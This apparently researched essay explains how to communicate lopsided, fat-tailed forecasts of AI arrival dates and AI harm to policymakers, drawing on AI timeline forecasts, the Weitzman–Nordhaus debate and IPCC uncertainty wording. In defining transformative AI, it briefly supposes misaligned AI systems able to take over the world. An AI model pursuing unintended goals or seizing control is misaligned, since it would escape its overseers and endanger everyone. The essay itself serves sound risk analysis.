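# Communicating skewed and fat-tailed uncertainty about advanced AI to policymakers

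## What AI forecasts look like as probability distributions

Forecasts of advanced AI mostly concern when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability and how much harm they could do. A forecast of the timing is called an AI timeline. Company heads, academics, forecasting websites and small research groups all publish timelines. Governments have reason to read them because the timing affects how soon they need rules, money and trained staff in place.

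Most careful forecasters use a probability distribution rather than a single date. The distribution gives the likelihood of each possible outcome, such as each possible year of arrival. On a chart, it is a curve that is higher over the years the forecaster finds more likely, and the total area under it is 100%. For AI the curve is usually lopsided, so reducing it to one figure loses a lot of information.

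### One forecast, term by term

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts for a research group called the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-read scenario from April 2025. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the arrival of an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since revised this forecast sharply. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. The older curve is out of date as a forecast, but it shows the typical shape of AI forecasts well.

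The mode is the single most likely value, here 2028. It is the peak of the curve, so it stands out most on the chart. Yet Kokotajlo put a 73% probability on the milestone arriving after 2028.

The median is the value with a 50% chance on either side. Ord gives it as 2030, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives December 2030, as of January 2026. The same post warns that the median can be confused with a similar figure. The group runs a computer model many times with different plausible settings and takes the median of the results. Running the model once with every setting at its own median value sometimes gives quite a different date. Several newspapers compared one kind of figure with the other and reported the difference as a change of mind.

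The mean is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's curve down by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything beyond. Placing each block of probability at the earliest date it could occupy, with the last 10% at 2050, gives a lower bound for the mean of about the end of 2031, a year after the median. How much later the actual mean falls depends heavily on that last 10%. Moving it from 2050 to an average of 2100 delays the mean by five years but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If a forecaster allows some chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean has no finite value.

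A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was 2027, so he saw a 10% chance of arrival by about then. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side. Its ends are not the earliest and latest possible dates, though people easily read them that way. Kokotajlo's interval was about 25 years wide, and he still gave the milestone a 20% chance of falling outside it.

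The breakdown by term also shows the risk of planning only for the most likely case. The next presidential term was the most likely of the four periods, but it had only 35% of the probability. An administration that prepared only for that term would have been unprepared in almost two out of three cases, including some in which the milestone arrived while it was still in office.

### Why the far side stretches

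A distribution is skewed when one side extends further than the other, so that its mode, median and mean differ. The long, thin part is called the tail. Counting from early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was about four years away. His 10th percentile was three years earlier than the median, and his 90th was at least twenty years later.

Forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive have a longer tail toward later dates, partly because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot happen before today. It could slip by a decade or a century, and there is no date by which it must arrive.

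The rest comes from how uncertainty about speed turns into uncertainty about dates. Suppose a forecaster expects the remaining work to take four years at the present pace, but thinks the true pace could just as easily be double or half that. The work would then take either two years or eight, which is two years less than expected or four years more. Kokotajlo's figures look roughly like this. His 10th percentile is about a quarter of his median wait, and his 90th is about six times the median.

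Slowing growth in computing power and the number of human researchers stretches the tail further. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project pointed out that both will grow more slowly over time. If AI needs ten times more computing power than expected, the delay will be much longer if supply is growing slowly by then. The same uncertainty about what AI requires therefore spans more years in late scenarios than in early ones. The forecaster also noted that, as a result, a year of disappointing progress can leave the group less certain about the date than before.

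Ord's own forecast is wider still. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years ahead. He is forecasting a somewhat different event, transformative AI, which he defines as systems that could take over the world if they were misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the gap between the two medians may therefore come from the definitions. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the median at 2038 and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. The two statements are consistent, because his forecast leaves up to a 10% chance of arrival before the three-year lower bound of his interval.

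Ord argues for a broad distribution on two grounds. Well-informed people from several fields disagree about the date, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range is assuming that the others are very unlikely to have better foresight. Many of those people also hold broad distributions. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his 80% interval covered about 25 years. Ord also cites a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide, and a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose combined forecast ran from years to centuries. Most of that evidence predates the fast progress of 2026, so the dates are outdated, but nearly every forecast he shows has a long right tail.

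### Harm is skewed in size

Forecasts of harm are also bounded on one side. Deaths or losses from AI cannot fall below zero, but they could reach any scale up to human extinction. A hypothetical forecast of deaths from AI over some period shows the effect of this asymmetry.

| Deaths | Chance of this outcome | Chance of at least this many | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0 |
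| 10,000 | 9% | 10% | 900 |
| 10 million | 0.9% | 1% | 90,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

The mode and median are both zero deaths, but the mean is about 1.09 million, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Such a distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that its extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Timeline forecasts also have long tails, but in a harm forecast the tail can account for nearly all of the expected loss.

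The third column gives exceedance probabilities, the chances that a quantity passes each stated threshold. What people in AI circles call p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is one such probability. The forecaster in the table has a p(doom) of 0.1% if the threshold is a billion deaths and 1% if it is ten million. The figure therefore depends on the speaker's threshold, and people choose different ones. It also leaves out the probability of disasters below the threshold. Two people could share a p(doom) of 0.1% while one of them thought a ten-million-death disaster was a hundred times likelier than the other did.

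### When there is no single distribution

All of this assumes that a forecaster can write down one distribution and stand by it. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) distinguish quantifiable uncertainty, which a single well-defined distribution can express, from ambiguity, which no single distribution can express because reasonable analysts looking at the same facts arrive at different distributions, or none.

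A century ago, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which can be measured, from "uncertainty", which cannot. Daniel Ellsberg later supplied the term "ambiguity", which he said grows as information becomes scarcer, less reliable or less unanimous. In his example, one urn holds fifty red and fifty black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences, because red and black would each have to be less likely than a half.

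One investigation in AI research shows both conditions. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 estimating how much faster the company Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval expresses quantifiable uncertainty. METR used one method and one set of data to calculate how far noise might have shifted the answer.

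When METR then changed the method, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of analysis, and was 1.4 with models from all developers in the data. This is ambiguity, because no calculation settles how much weight each choice deserves. The evidence behind the broader conclusions was even harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that much of the material Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain how to read it.

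Arrival dates have the same problem. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model at the end of 2025, its expected date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this largely to assuming smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. The shift was about as long as the whole period from early 2026 to Kokotajlo's median. Forecasters try to allow for this sensitivity to assumptions. The group publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts beside the model's raw output, and its members adjust the dates by hand for what the model may have missed. These adjustments are judgements that sensible people will make differently.

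Ord and the sea-level researchers differ, at least in emphasis, on how to handle disagreement among experts. Ord looks at the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose medians lay far apart, and suggests that one could do a lot worse than blend the three into one broad curve. The blend gives analysts a well-defined distribution, which Kopp and colleagues note is necessary for cost-benefit analysis. But blending requires weights, and Kopp and colleagues describe ambiguity as the state in which analysts lack the confidence to assign weights or cannot agree on them. A blended curve also doesn't show whether the three experts are each unsure or are each confident and contradict one another, and an official might well respond differently to the two cases. Ord's blend seems a reasonable default for personal planning, but in advice to a government the disagreement is probably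 worth reporting as well.

### What reaches the official

A minister or senior official may have only a few minutes to consider an AI forecast before deciding, say, whether to introduce a bill this session or fund a programme that needs six years to produce results. Nobody can legislate for a whole probability distribution, so somebody will simplify the forecast before it becomes policy. Coastal planners face the same difficulty. Kopp and colleagues describe how building codes and land-use plans often reduce full sea-level projections to a few reference scenarios, because the full projections are too complicated for many uses.

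Forecasts of advanced AI are usually simplified to a single date. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean something like three to five, though Kokotajlo's curve had a 10% chance within one year and another 10% beyond twenty-five. He also expects listeners to treat a named year as a deadline, after which they may complain that nothing has happened. He offers no experimental evidence for either impression. Giving ministers the full range worries him too, because he fears that if they hear many dates are credible, they will pick the one that suits them, like a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as though it won't.

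Dates in the press can be even harder to use, because some give only the earliest part of a forecast. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a November article in the defence outlet Defense One, had a headline stating that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The same words could have described both Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for expert-level AI, in which he gave 2027 a chance of about 10%, and his group's November estimate of 35–65% for arrival before 2028.

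## Why one number misstates a skewed distribution

A forecaster who tells a minister that an AI milestone is eight years away has picked one point, usually the median, from a curve whose other points can lie far from it. A worked example illustrates how far. The example is hypothetical, but its main curve is narrower relative to its median than Kokotajlo's or Ord's.

### One median, many curves

A waiting time is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a forecaster who thinks in terms of multiples, such as one who thinks the pace could as easily double as halve. The median, m, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determine the whole curve, and σ sets its width. The mode is m × e^(−σ²) and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2), where e is about 2.718. The 10th percentile is m divided by e^(1.28σ), and the 90th is m multiplied by e^(1.28σ).

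| Years from now | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 6.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean | 9.1 | 13.2 | 24.6 |
| 10th percentile | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 90th percentile | 15.2 | 28.8 | 54.7 |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | 31% | 16% | 7% |

"Eight years" is an accurate report of the median in all three columns. In the middle column, the mode is 2.9 years, but the event has only a 16% chance of arriving by then, and the twelve months around that peak hold about 8% of the probability. The mean is 13.2 years, and there is a 69% chance that the event will arrive sooner. A newspaper could accurately report this forecast as three, eight or thirteen years, depending on whether it used the mode, median or mean.

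The peak comes so early because the probability of short waits is spread over fewer years. The chance of arrival is about 26% for both years 4 to 8 and years 8 to 16. The second period is twice as long, so each year in it has, on average, half the probability.

Published AI forecasts can be even more skewed than a lognormal distribution. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when an AI could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. Those dates are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the end of 2025. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. Lifland's ratios were about four and nine.

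The group has since revised those dates, but the way Lifland reached them is still useful. His computer model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then moved both later by hand, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. This shifted the median by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, so anyone who followed only the median would have missed most of the change.

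### Slipping without being wrong

Suppose five years pass without the event in the middle column. The forecaster gave that a 68% chance, so it is not surprising. The first five years of the curve are now ruled out, and the forecaster has to spread all the probability over the rest. The new median splits the remaining 68% in half, which puts it 12.1 years from the original start. The headline date has moved four years later, although the forecaster has kept the same curve and learned only that the event has not happened yet.

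After five years without the event, the median remaining wait has fallen only from 8 years to 7.1. After ten years, it is 8.2, longer than at the start. The 80% interval also widens, from a span of 26.6 years at the start to a range of 1 to 30.5 years ahead after five years.

Evidence can still count against such a forecast. Suppose a rival forecaster had started with a median of 20 years and the same σ, and so gave five quiet years a 92% chance, against the first forecaster's 68%. After five quiet years, someone who began by trusting them equally should put about 57% on the rival. That shift is much smaller than a headline about a four-year delay would suggest. Real forecasts also change with news about the technology itself, which can move them the other way, as it did for the AI Futures Project in 2026.

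### Matching the figure to the decision

The right summary depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose an agency must choose a date by which to have a licensing scheme ready, and each year of error does the same harm whether the scheme comes too early or too late. The best date is the median. If the agency picked an earlier date, moving it a month later would reduce the error in more than half of the possible cases. If it picked a date after the median, the same would be true of moving it a month earlier.

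If the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, so that a four-year miss is sixteen times as bad as a one-year miss, the best choice is the mean, which the few very long waits pull out to 13.2 years. The mean is also the right figure for costs that add up each year. A government that pays £10 million a year for a monitoring unit until the milestone arrives faces an expected bill of £132 million, but a budget based on the median would set aside only £80 million.

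The mode suits a bet that pays only for naming the right year. Few public decisions look like that bet.

Preparing too late for advanced AI is probably worse than preparing too early, since rules that come after the systems they govern may lead to much more damage than rules that sit unused for a while. Suppose each year of being late does nine times as much harm as a year of being early. Moving the ready date back by one day then adds nine units of harm if the event has already happened by that date, and saves one unit if it hasn't. At the best date, the expected harm and savings are equal, which happens when the chance that the event has already come is one in ten. The agency should therefore prepare for the 10th percentile, about 2.2 years. In general, the right percentile is the harm from being a year early divided by the sum of the harms from being a year early and a year late.

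If being ready one year early counts as a loss of 1, preparing for the best date, 2.2 years away, has an expected loss of 11.7. The expected loss is 24.3 for the median, about twice as much, and 50.5 for the mean. The mode does almost as well as the best date, at 11.9, but only because it happens to lie near the 10th percentile on this curve.

If being early were nine times as harmful as being late, perhaps because a premature rule would lock in a bad standard, the same calculation would give the 90th percentile, 28.8 years. Two ministries can therefore read the same forecast correctly and prepare for dates more than 26 years apart. The forecaster can't settle which ratio is right, because that is a policy judgement. An official who plans on the median is in effect assuming a ratio of one to one, often without noticing. The answer also depends on the width of the curve. If σ is 0.5 and being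 late is nine times as harmful, the calculation gives 4.2 years instead of 2.2, although the median is the same.

Real costs are rarely this simple. They may jump at some point, for instance if a late rule is useless, and forecasters often know least about the earliest percentiles. The example still shows why a forecaster who doesn't know what the reader has to decide would do better to give several percentiles than one.

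### Likeliest steps and median settings

Officials receive some forecasts as stories. A scenario writer starts from today, writes down what is most likely to happen next, and repeats this from there. Each step is the best single guess, but the date at the end is usually too early.

Suppose a milestone needs four steps in sequence, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A scenario that assumes the most likely length for every step, one year, reaches the milestone after four years. That is the earliest possible date, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The median for the whole sequence is seven years, the mean is 7.6 and the most likely total is eight. A step can finish only so far ahead of the guess but can fall far behind it, so over several steps the delays tend to outweigh the time saved.

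The same problem arises with sequences of events as well as durations. If a story has ten independent turning points and follows the likelier outcome at each, with a 70% chance of being right each time, it has a 3% chance of being right throughout, and a reader should expect about three surprises. Scenario writers know this and often smooth their stories to make them feel typical, which makes it harder to say which statistic the final date represents. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-writers had tried to describe what was most likely, but did not say whether that meant the median or the mode for dates.

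Running a computer model once on median inputs can also give a different result from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The two agree if there is only one input and raising it always moves the output in the same direction, because half of the possible outputs then lie on each side of the single-run result. With several inputs, they generally differ. Suppose an AI system needs both enough computing power and a research breakthrough, and the waits for the two are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 8 years and a σ of 1. A single run on the medians gives 8 years. But there is only a one-in-four chance that both will be in place by then, and the median wait for both is 13.8 years.

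If either input would be enough on its own, the model fed with medians still gives 8 years, but there is a 75% chance of arrival by then and the true median is 4.6 years. Using medians can therefore give a date that is too early when both inputs are required, or too late when either is enough. Real models mix the two cases, so no rule of thumb can correct the error. The AI Futures Project now lists the modal year, the median date and the date with median settings in separate columns.

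### When the tail carries the average

A lognormal waiting time has a long but mild tail. The longest 1% of waits in the middle column account for about 9% of the mean. Conte and Kelly (2021), who reviewed fat tails in environmental economics, class the lognormal as heavy-tailed, between thin and fat. Forecasts of harm can have much fatter tails.

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum loss, the chance of a loss greater than x is (minimum ÷ x) raised to a power called the exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. If losses from some kind of accident follow this distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum of £1 million, the median loss is £1.9 million, the mean is £11 million, and 93% of accidents cost less than the mean. The worst 1% of accidents account for about 66% of the expected loss, and the worst one in a million still account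 for more than a quarter. A regulator with records of only twenty such accidents would usually calculate an average well below £11 million, because the records would not yet include the rare, very large losses that make up most of the mean.

Small changes in the exponent can change the mean greatly. The mean is the minimum loss multiplied by α/(α − 1), where α is the exponent. With a minimum loss of £1 million, lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.05 raises the mean from £6 million to £21 million, but the median only from £1.8 million to £1.9 million. At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At exactly 1, losses between £10 million and £100 million add £2.3 million to the mean, losses between £100 million and £1 billion add another £2.3 million, and so does every further tenfold range.

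Losses are always finite, but real data, such as pandemic deaths, can look as if their mean were infinite. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) gathered 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Fitting the tail gave an exponent of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite. After they accounted for the fact that no disease can kill more people than are alive, the mean became finite, at about 7 million. The simple average had been too low by almost a third. Cirillo and Taleb contrast planning on averages with the practice of Dutch engineers, who used statistics on the highest sea levels to decide how tall to build dykes.

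The middle of a curve reveals very little about how fat its tail is. Martin Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares two curves for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both put a 50% chance on more than 3°C and a 15% chance on more than 4.5°C, but one has a Pareto tail and the other has the thin tail of a bell curve. The Pareto curve puts a 1.4% chance on more than 10°C and the bell curve puts 0.00007%, a 20,000-fold difference. A minister who received only the median and the 85th percentile could not tell which curve they came from.

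### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the possible outcomes of a policy, each weighted by its probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that when the distribution has a fat tail, unlikely extreme outcomes can dominate this sum, a result he called the dismal theorem.

An analyst estimating the spread of possible outcomes from limited data is uncertain about the spread itself, and so has to average over narrow and wide bell curves. The wide curves may be unlikely, but they account for nearly all of the probability of extreme outcomes, so the average has a fat tail even though each curve has a thin one. More data thins the tail but never removes the problem, because disasters are rare and a finite record contains few or none of them.

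Weitzman then assumes, as economists commonly do, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, and that its worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He measures the size of a disaster by the fall in the logarithm of consumption. As disasters get bigger, their probability shrinks like a power of their size, while the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially and so eventually outweighs the falling probability. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a society that took this result at face value would give up almost anything today to secure that unit.

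Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, by analogy with how economists value a reduced risk of death. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per head, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on the value chosen, which he thought could be estimated to within a factor of ten at best. Cutting off the tail at some convenient point has the same problem, since moving the cut changes the answer.

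Even a very fat-tailed distribution for temperature hardly affects climate policy if the model assumes that extreme warming does only mild damage. In a standard climate model of the time, 10°C of warming reduced world output by 19%. Weitzman calculated that, after two centuries of growth at 2% a year, this loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times.

### Nordhaus's reply

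That damage formula came from the economist William Nordhaus, who had warned against extending it to very high temperatures. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus agreed that tails matter but disputed that climate change met the theorem's conditions. He pictured planners deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build, considering first the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then the worst in a thousand, ten thousand and so on. Often the safe distance hardly changes. Sometimes it grows a good deal and then settles, which he called weak tail dominance. Under the dismal theorem, which he called a case of strong tail dominance, the distance never settles and there is no best policy.

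Nordhaus objected to Weitzman's assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a number with hundreds of thousands of zeros, which no society would do. If ruin is dreadful but only finitely bad, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

Nordhaus also looked for the fat tail in economic history, using falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a Pareto exponent of about 4, or about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinity arises only if a measure of risk aversion exceeds this exponent by more than one. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

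These data seem weak on what matters most, the global collapse that Weitzman was worried about. The record cannot contain one, and each country that collapsed did so while others could still trade with it, lend to it or send food.

Nordhaus's remaining point, that the theorem contains no policies, is harder to answer. Unlimited loss from an asteroid that nobody could deflect would make no difference to any decision. Likewise, a small chance of AI catastrophe should influence an official's choice to the extent that some available option changes that chance, and the probability alone doesn't include this information.

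Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same assumption about consumption in his own climate models, and argued that if it gave absurd results in the tail, those models were fragile too. He accepted that his way of pooling climate studies might overstate the tail, but said a 2% chance instead of 5% would still disturb him.

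A cap on losses weakens the common inference that a fatter tail always justifies more spending. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, Weitzman's Pareto curve gives a 25% chance of at least 5°C of warming, and his bell curve gives 29%. For at least 10°C, the chances are 3.2% and 0.1%. If only these two levels of damage are counted, the bell curve gives the larger expected loss unless 10°C is more than about 2.3 times as bad as 5°C. So the shape of the tail can't settle how much to spend without a judgement about how bad the extremes would be.

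The two economists disagreed less in practice than talk of infinity suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, gives numerical support for a middle position, that tails matter a great deal without making the expected loss infinite. He estimated that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a chance of 5% or less. That loss feeds into the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions. He adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, also have a chance of 5% or less.

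The first half of Weitzman's argument applies to AI at least as well as to climate, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a tail. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" beside asteroids among the possibilities that deserve careful attention. An official can therefore learn little from an average harm from AI unless the forecaster also gives the largest loss counted in it.

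### Precaution and its limits

One response to such an unstable average is to stop averaging. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for "ruin", meaning harm that is irreversible and spread across a whole system, such as human extinction. They would forbid any action that carries a suspected risk of ruin unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply the rule narrowly. It covers genetically modified crops but not nuclear power stations, because the harm from a nuclear accident is comparatively limited and better understood.

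Taleb and colleagues base part of their case on repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin sounds acceptable once, but over 1,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is about 10%, and over 10,000 it is 63%. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays the same each time. If people learned enough from each repetition to halve the remaining risk, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. The argument does not establish whether the risk from successive generations of AI is closer to constant or shrinking.

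Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because its effects last forever, and that any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. Nordhaus's asteroid objection applies fully here. They partly answer it by arguing that some risks are effectively zero, because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That answer can exempt familiar natural processes from the rule, but it doesn't help with a new technology.

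Refusing to act may also carry some chance of ruin. A government that bans an AI system might reduce the risk of losing control of it but slightly raise the risk from a pandemic that the system could have helped to stop. If both choices have infinite expected loss, the official cannot use the rule to choose between them. The official then has to estimate how likely ruin is under each choice, which means estimating the small probabilities that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

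## How climate and AI assessments word uncertainty

Governments learned about the climate tail that Weitzman and Nordhaus argued over mainly through a few carefully chosen words, most of them from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC uses calibrated language, which means that its rules tie certain words to fixed ranges of probability. No official body has done this for longer across so large a scientific field, so the IPCC's record is the best guide to how such language could work for AI forecasts.

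### The two scales

The current rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out two scales. One of them, the likelihood scale, gives the probability that an event will happen or that a quantity lies within a stated range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
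| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | over 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is also "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer that authors give a full distribution or a numerical range when they have enough information. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

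The other scale expresses confidence in a finding, from "very low" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement behind the finding as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula determines it from the two ratings, and two teams could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. The IPCC's previous guidance attached numbers to the confidence levels, but the 2010 note removed them, and readers are not supposed to treat "high confidence" as a probability.

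### Choosing a term

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings. When evidence is strong and agreement is high, they state a confidence level or a probability. In cases between these, they give one of these if they can. The form of the statement depends on how much they know about the quantity.

| What the authors know | What they write |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or its causes are poorly understood | Ratings of evidence and agreement only, with the governing factors |
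| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings, with the assumptions |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term, if confidence is high or very high |
| A whole probability distribution | A chart or a set of percentiles, with numbers for the tails where possible |

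Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that teams tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so they advise each member to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to describe the tails, in numbers if possible and in words if not.

AI forecasts would fall in very different rows of this table. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models would probably fit the row for a range. The chance that AI causes human extinction would go in the top row, where authors give neither a probability nor a confidence level, only a summary such as "limited evidence, low agreement". That describes the research fairly but doesn't help an official decide how much to spend on prevention.

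### What the words leave out

A "likely range" has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, so up to 34% of the probability can lie outside it, and the phrase does not show how much falls on each side. Suppose forecasters tell a minister that an AI milestone is likely to arrive in 3 to 12 years. That statement fits a forecaster who puts 30% on an earlier arrival and 4% on a later one, and also one who puts 4% on earlier and 30% on later. If the minister aims to have rules ready in three years, the first forecaster sees a more than seven times greater chance than the second that the milestone will arrive before the rules.

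Terms for unlikely events are even less informative. "Unlikely" covers both a 30% chance and a 0.03% chance, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a hundred and one in a million. These differences matter little for a minor harm, but for a fat-tailed one they can determine whether extreme outcomes account for most of the expected harm.

### Climate sensitivity in three reports

Climate sensitivity has a long upper tail because of the way feedbacks amplify warming. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour increase this to roughly 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), where f measures their strength. If f is 0.6, the warming is 3°C. Lowering f by 0.15 gives 2.2°C, and raising it by the same amount gives 4.8°C. Symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks therefore makes the uncertainty about warming skew upward.

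For decades the standard range for climate sensitivity was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. IPCC (2007) traces it to a 1979 US National Research Council report. The IPCC repeated the range until 2001 without giving a best estimate or a probability that the true value lay outside it. Each of its next three reports changed the wording.

| Report | Best estimate | Likely range | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
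| 2007 | about 3°C | 2–4.5°C | very unlikely below 1.5°C | no probability; values well above 4.5°C not excluded |
| 2013 | none | 1.5–4.5°C | extremely unlikely below 1°C | very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) |
| 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | very likely range starts at 2°C (high confidence) | very likely range ends at 5°C (medium confidence) |

IPCC (2007) records that most published distributions of climate sensitivity stretched well past 4.5°C, and that studies of past climate could not rule out 6°C or more. One reason was that pollution particles might have been cooling the planet strongly and hiding much of the warming from greenhouse gases. Each study made different assumptions, and there was no established way to combine the results into one distribution, so IPCC (2007) gave no 95th percentile. In the terms of Kopp and colleagues, it left the ambiguity unquantified. Its wording about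 the upper end is consistent with both Weitzman's thin-tailed curve and his fat-tailed one.

In 2013 the IPCC gave a probability for very high climate sensitivity but no best estimate. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes the wording in full, including the statement that more than 6°C was "very unlikely", which means a chance of at most 10%. In a footnote reproduced by Pearce (2013), the IPCC explained that it omitted the best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. An official who followed only that figure would have seen it disappear, although the report described the upper end more precisely than before. Even so, the wording was consistent with any chance from zero to 34% that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C.

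The 2021 report narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence. In the physical-science volume, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) restored the best estimate of 3°C and gave two ranges, one inside the other. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between the two sides, sensitivity has about a 17% chance of exceeding 4°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C. The nested ranges come closest to a usable account of the tail because they show the lopsided shape in a way that one range cannot. The wider range extends 2°C above the best estimate but only 1°C below it.

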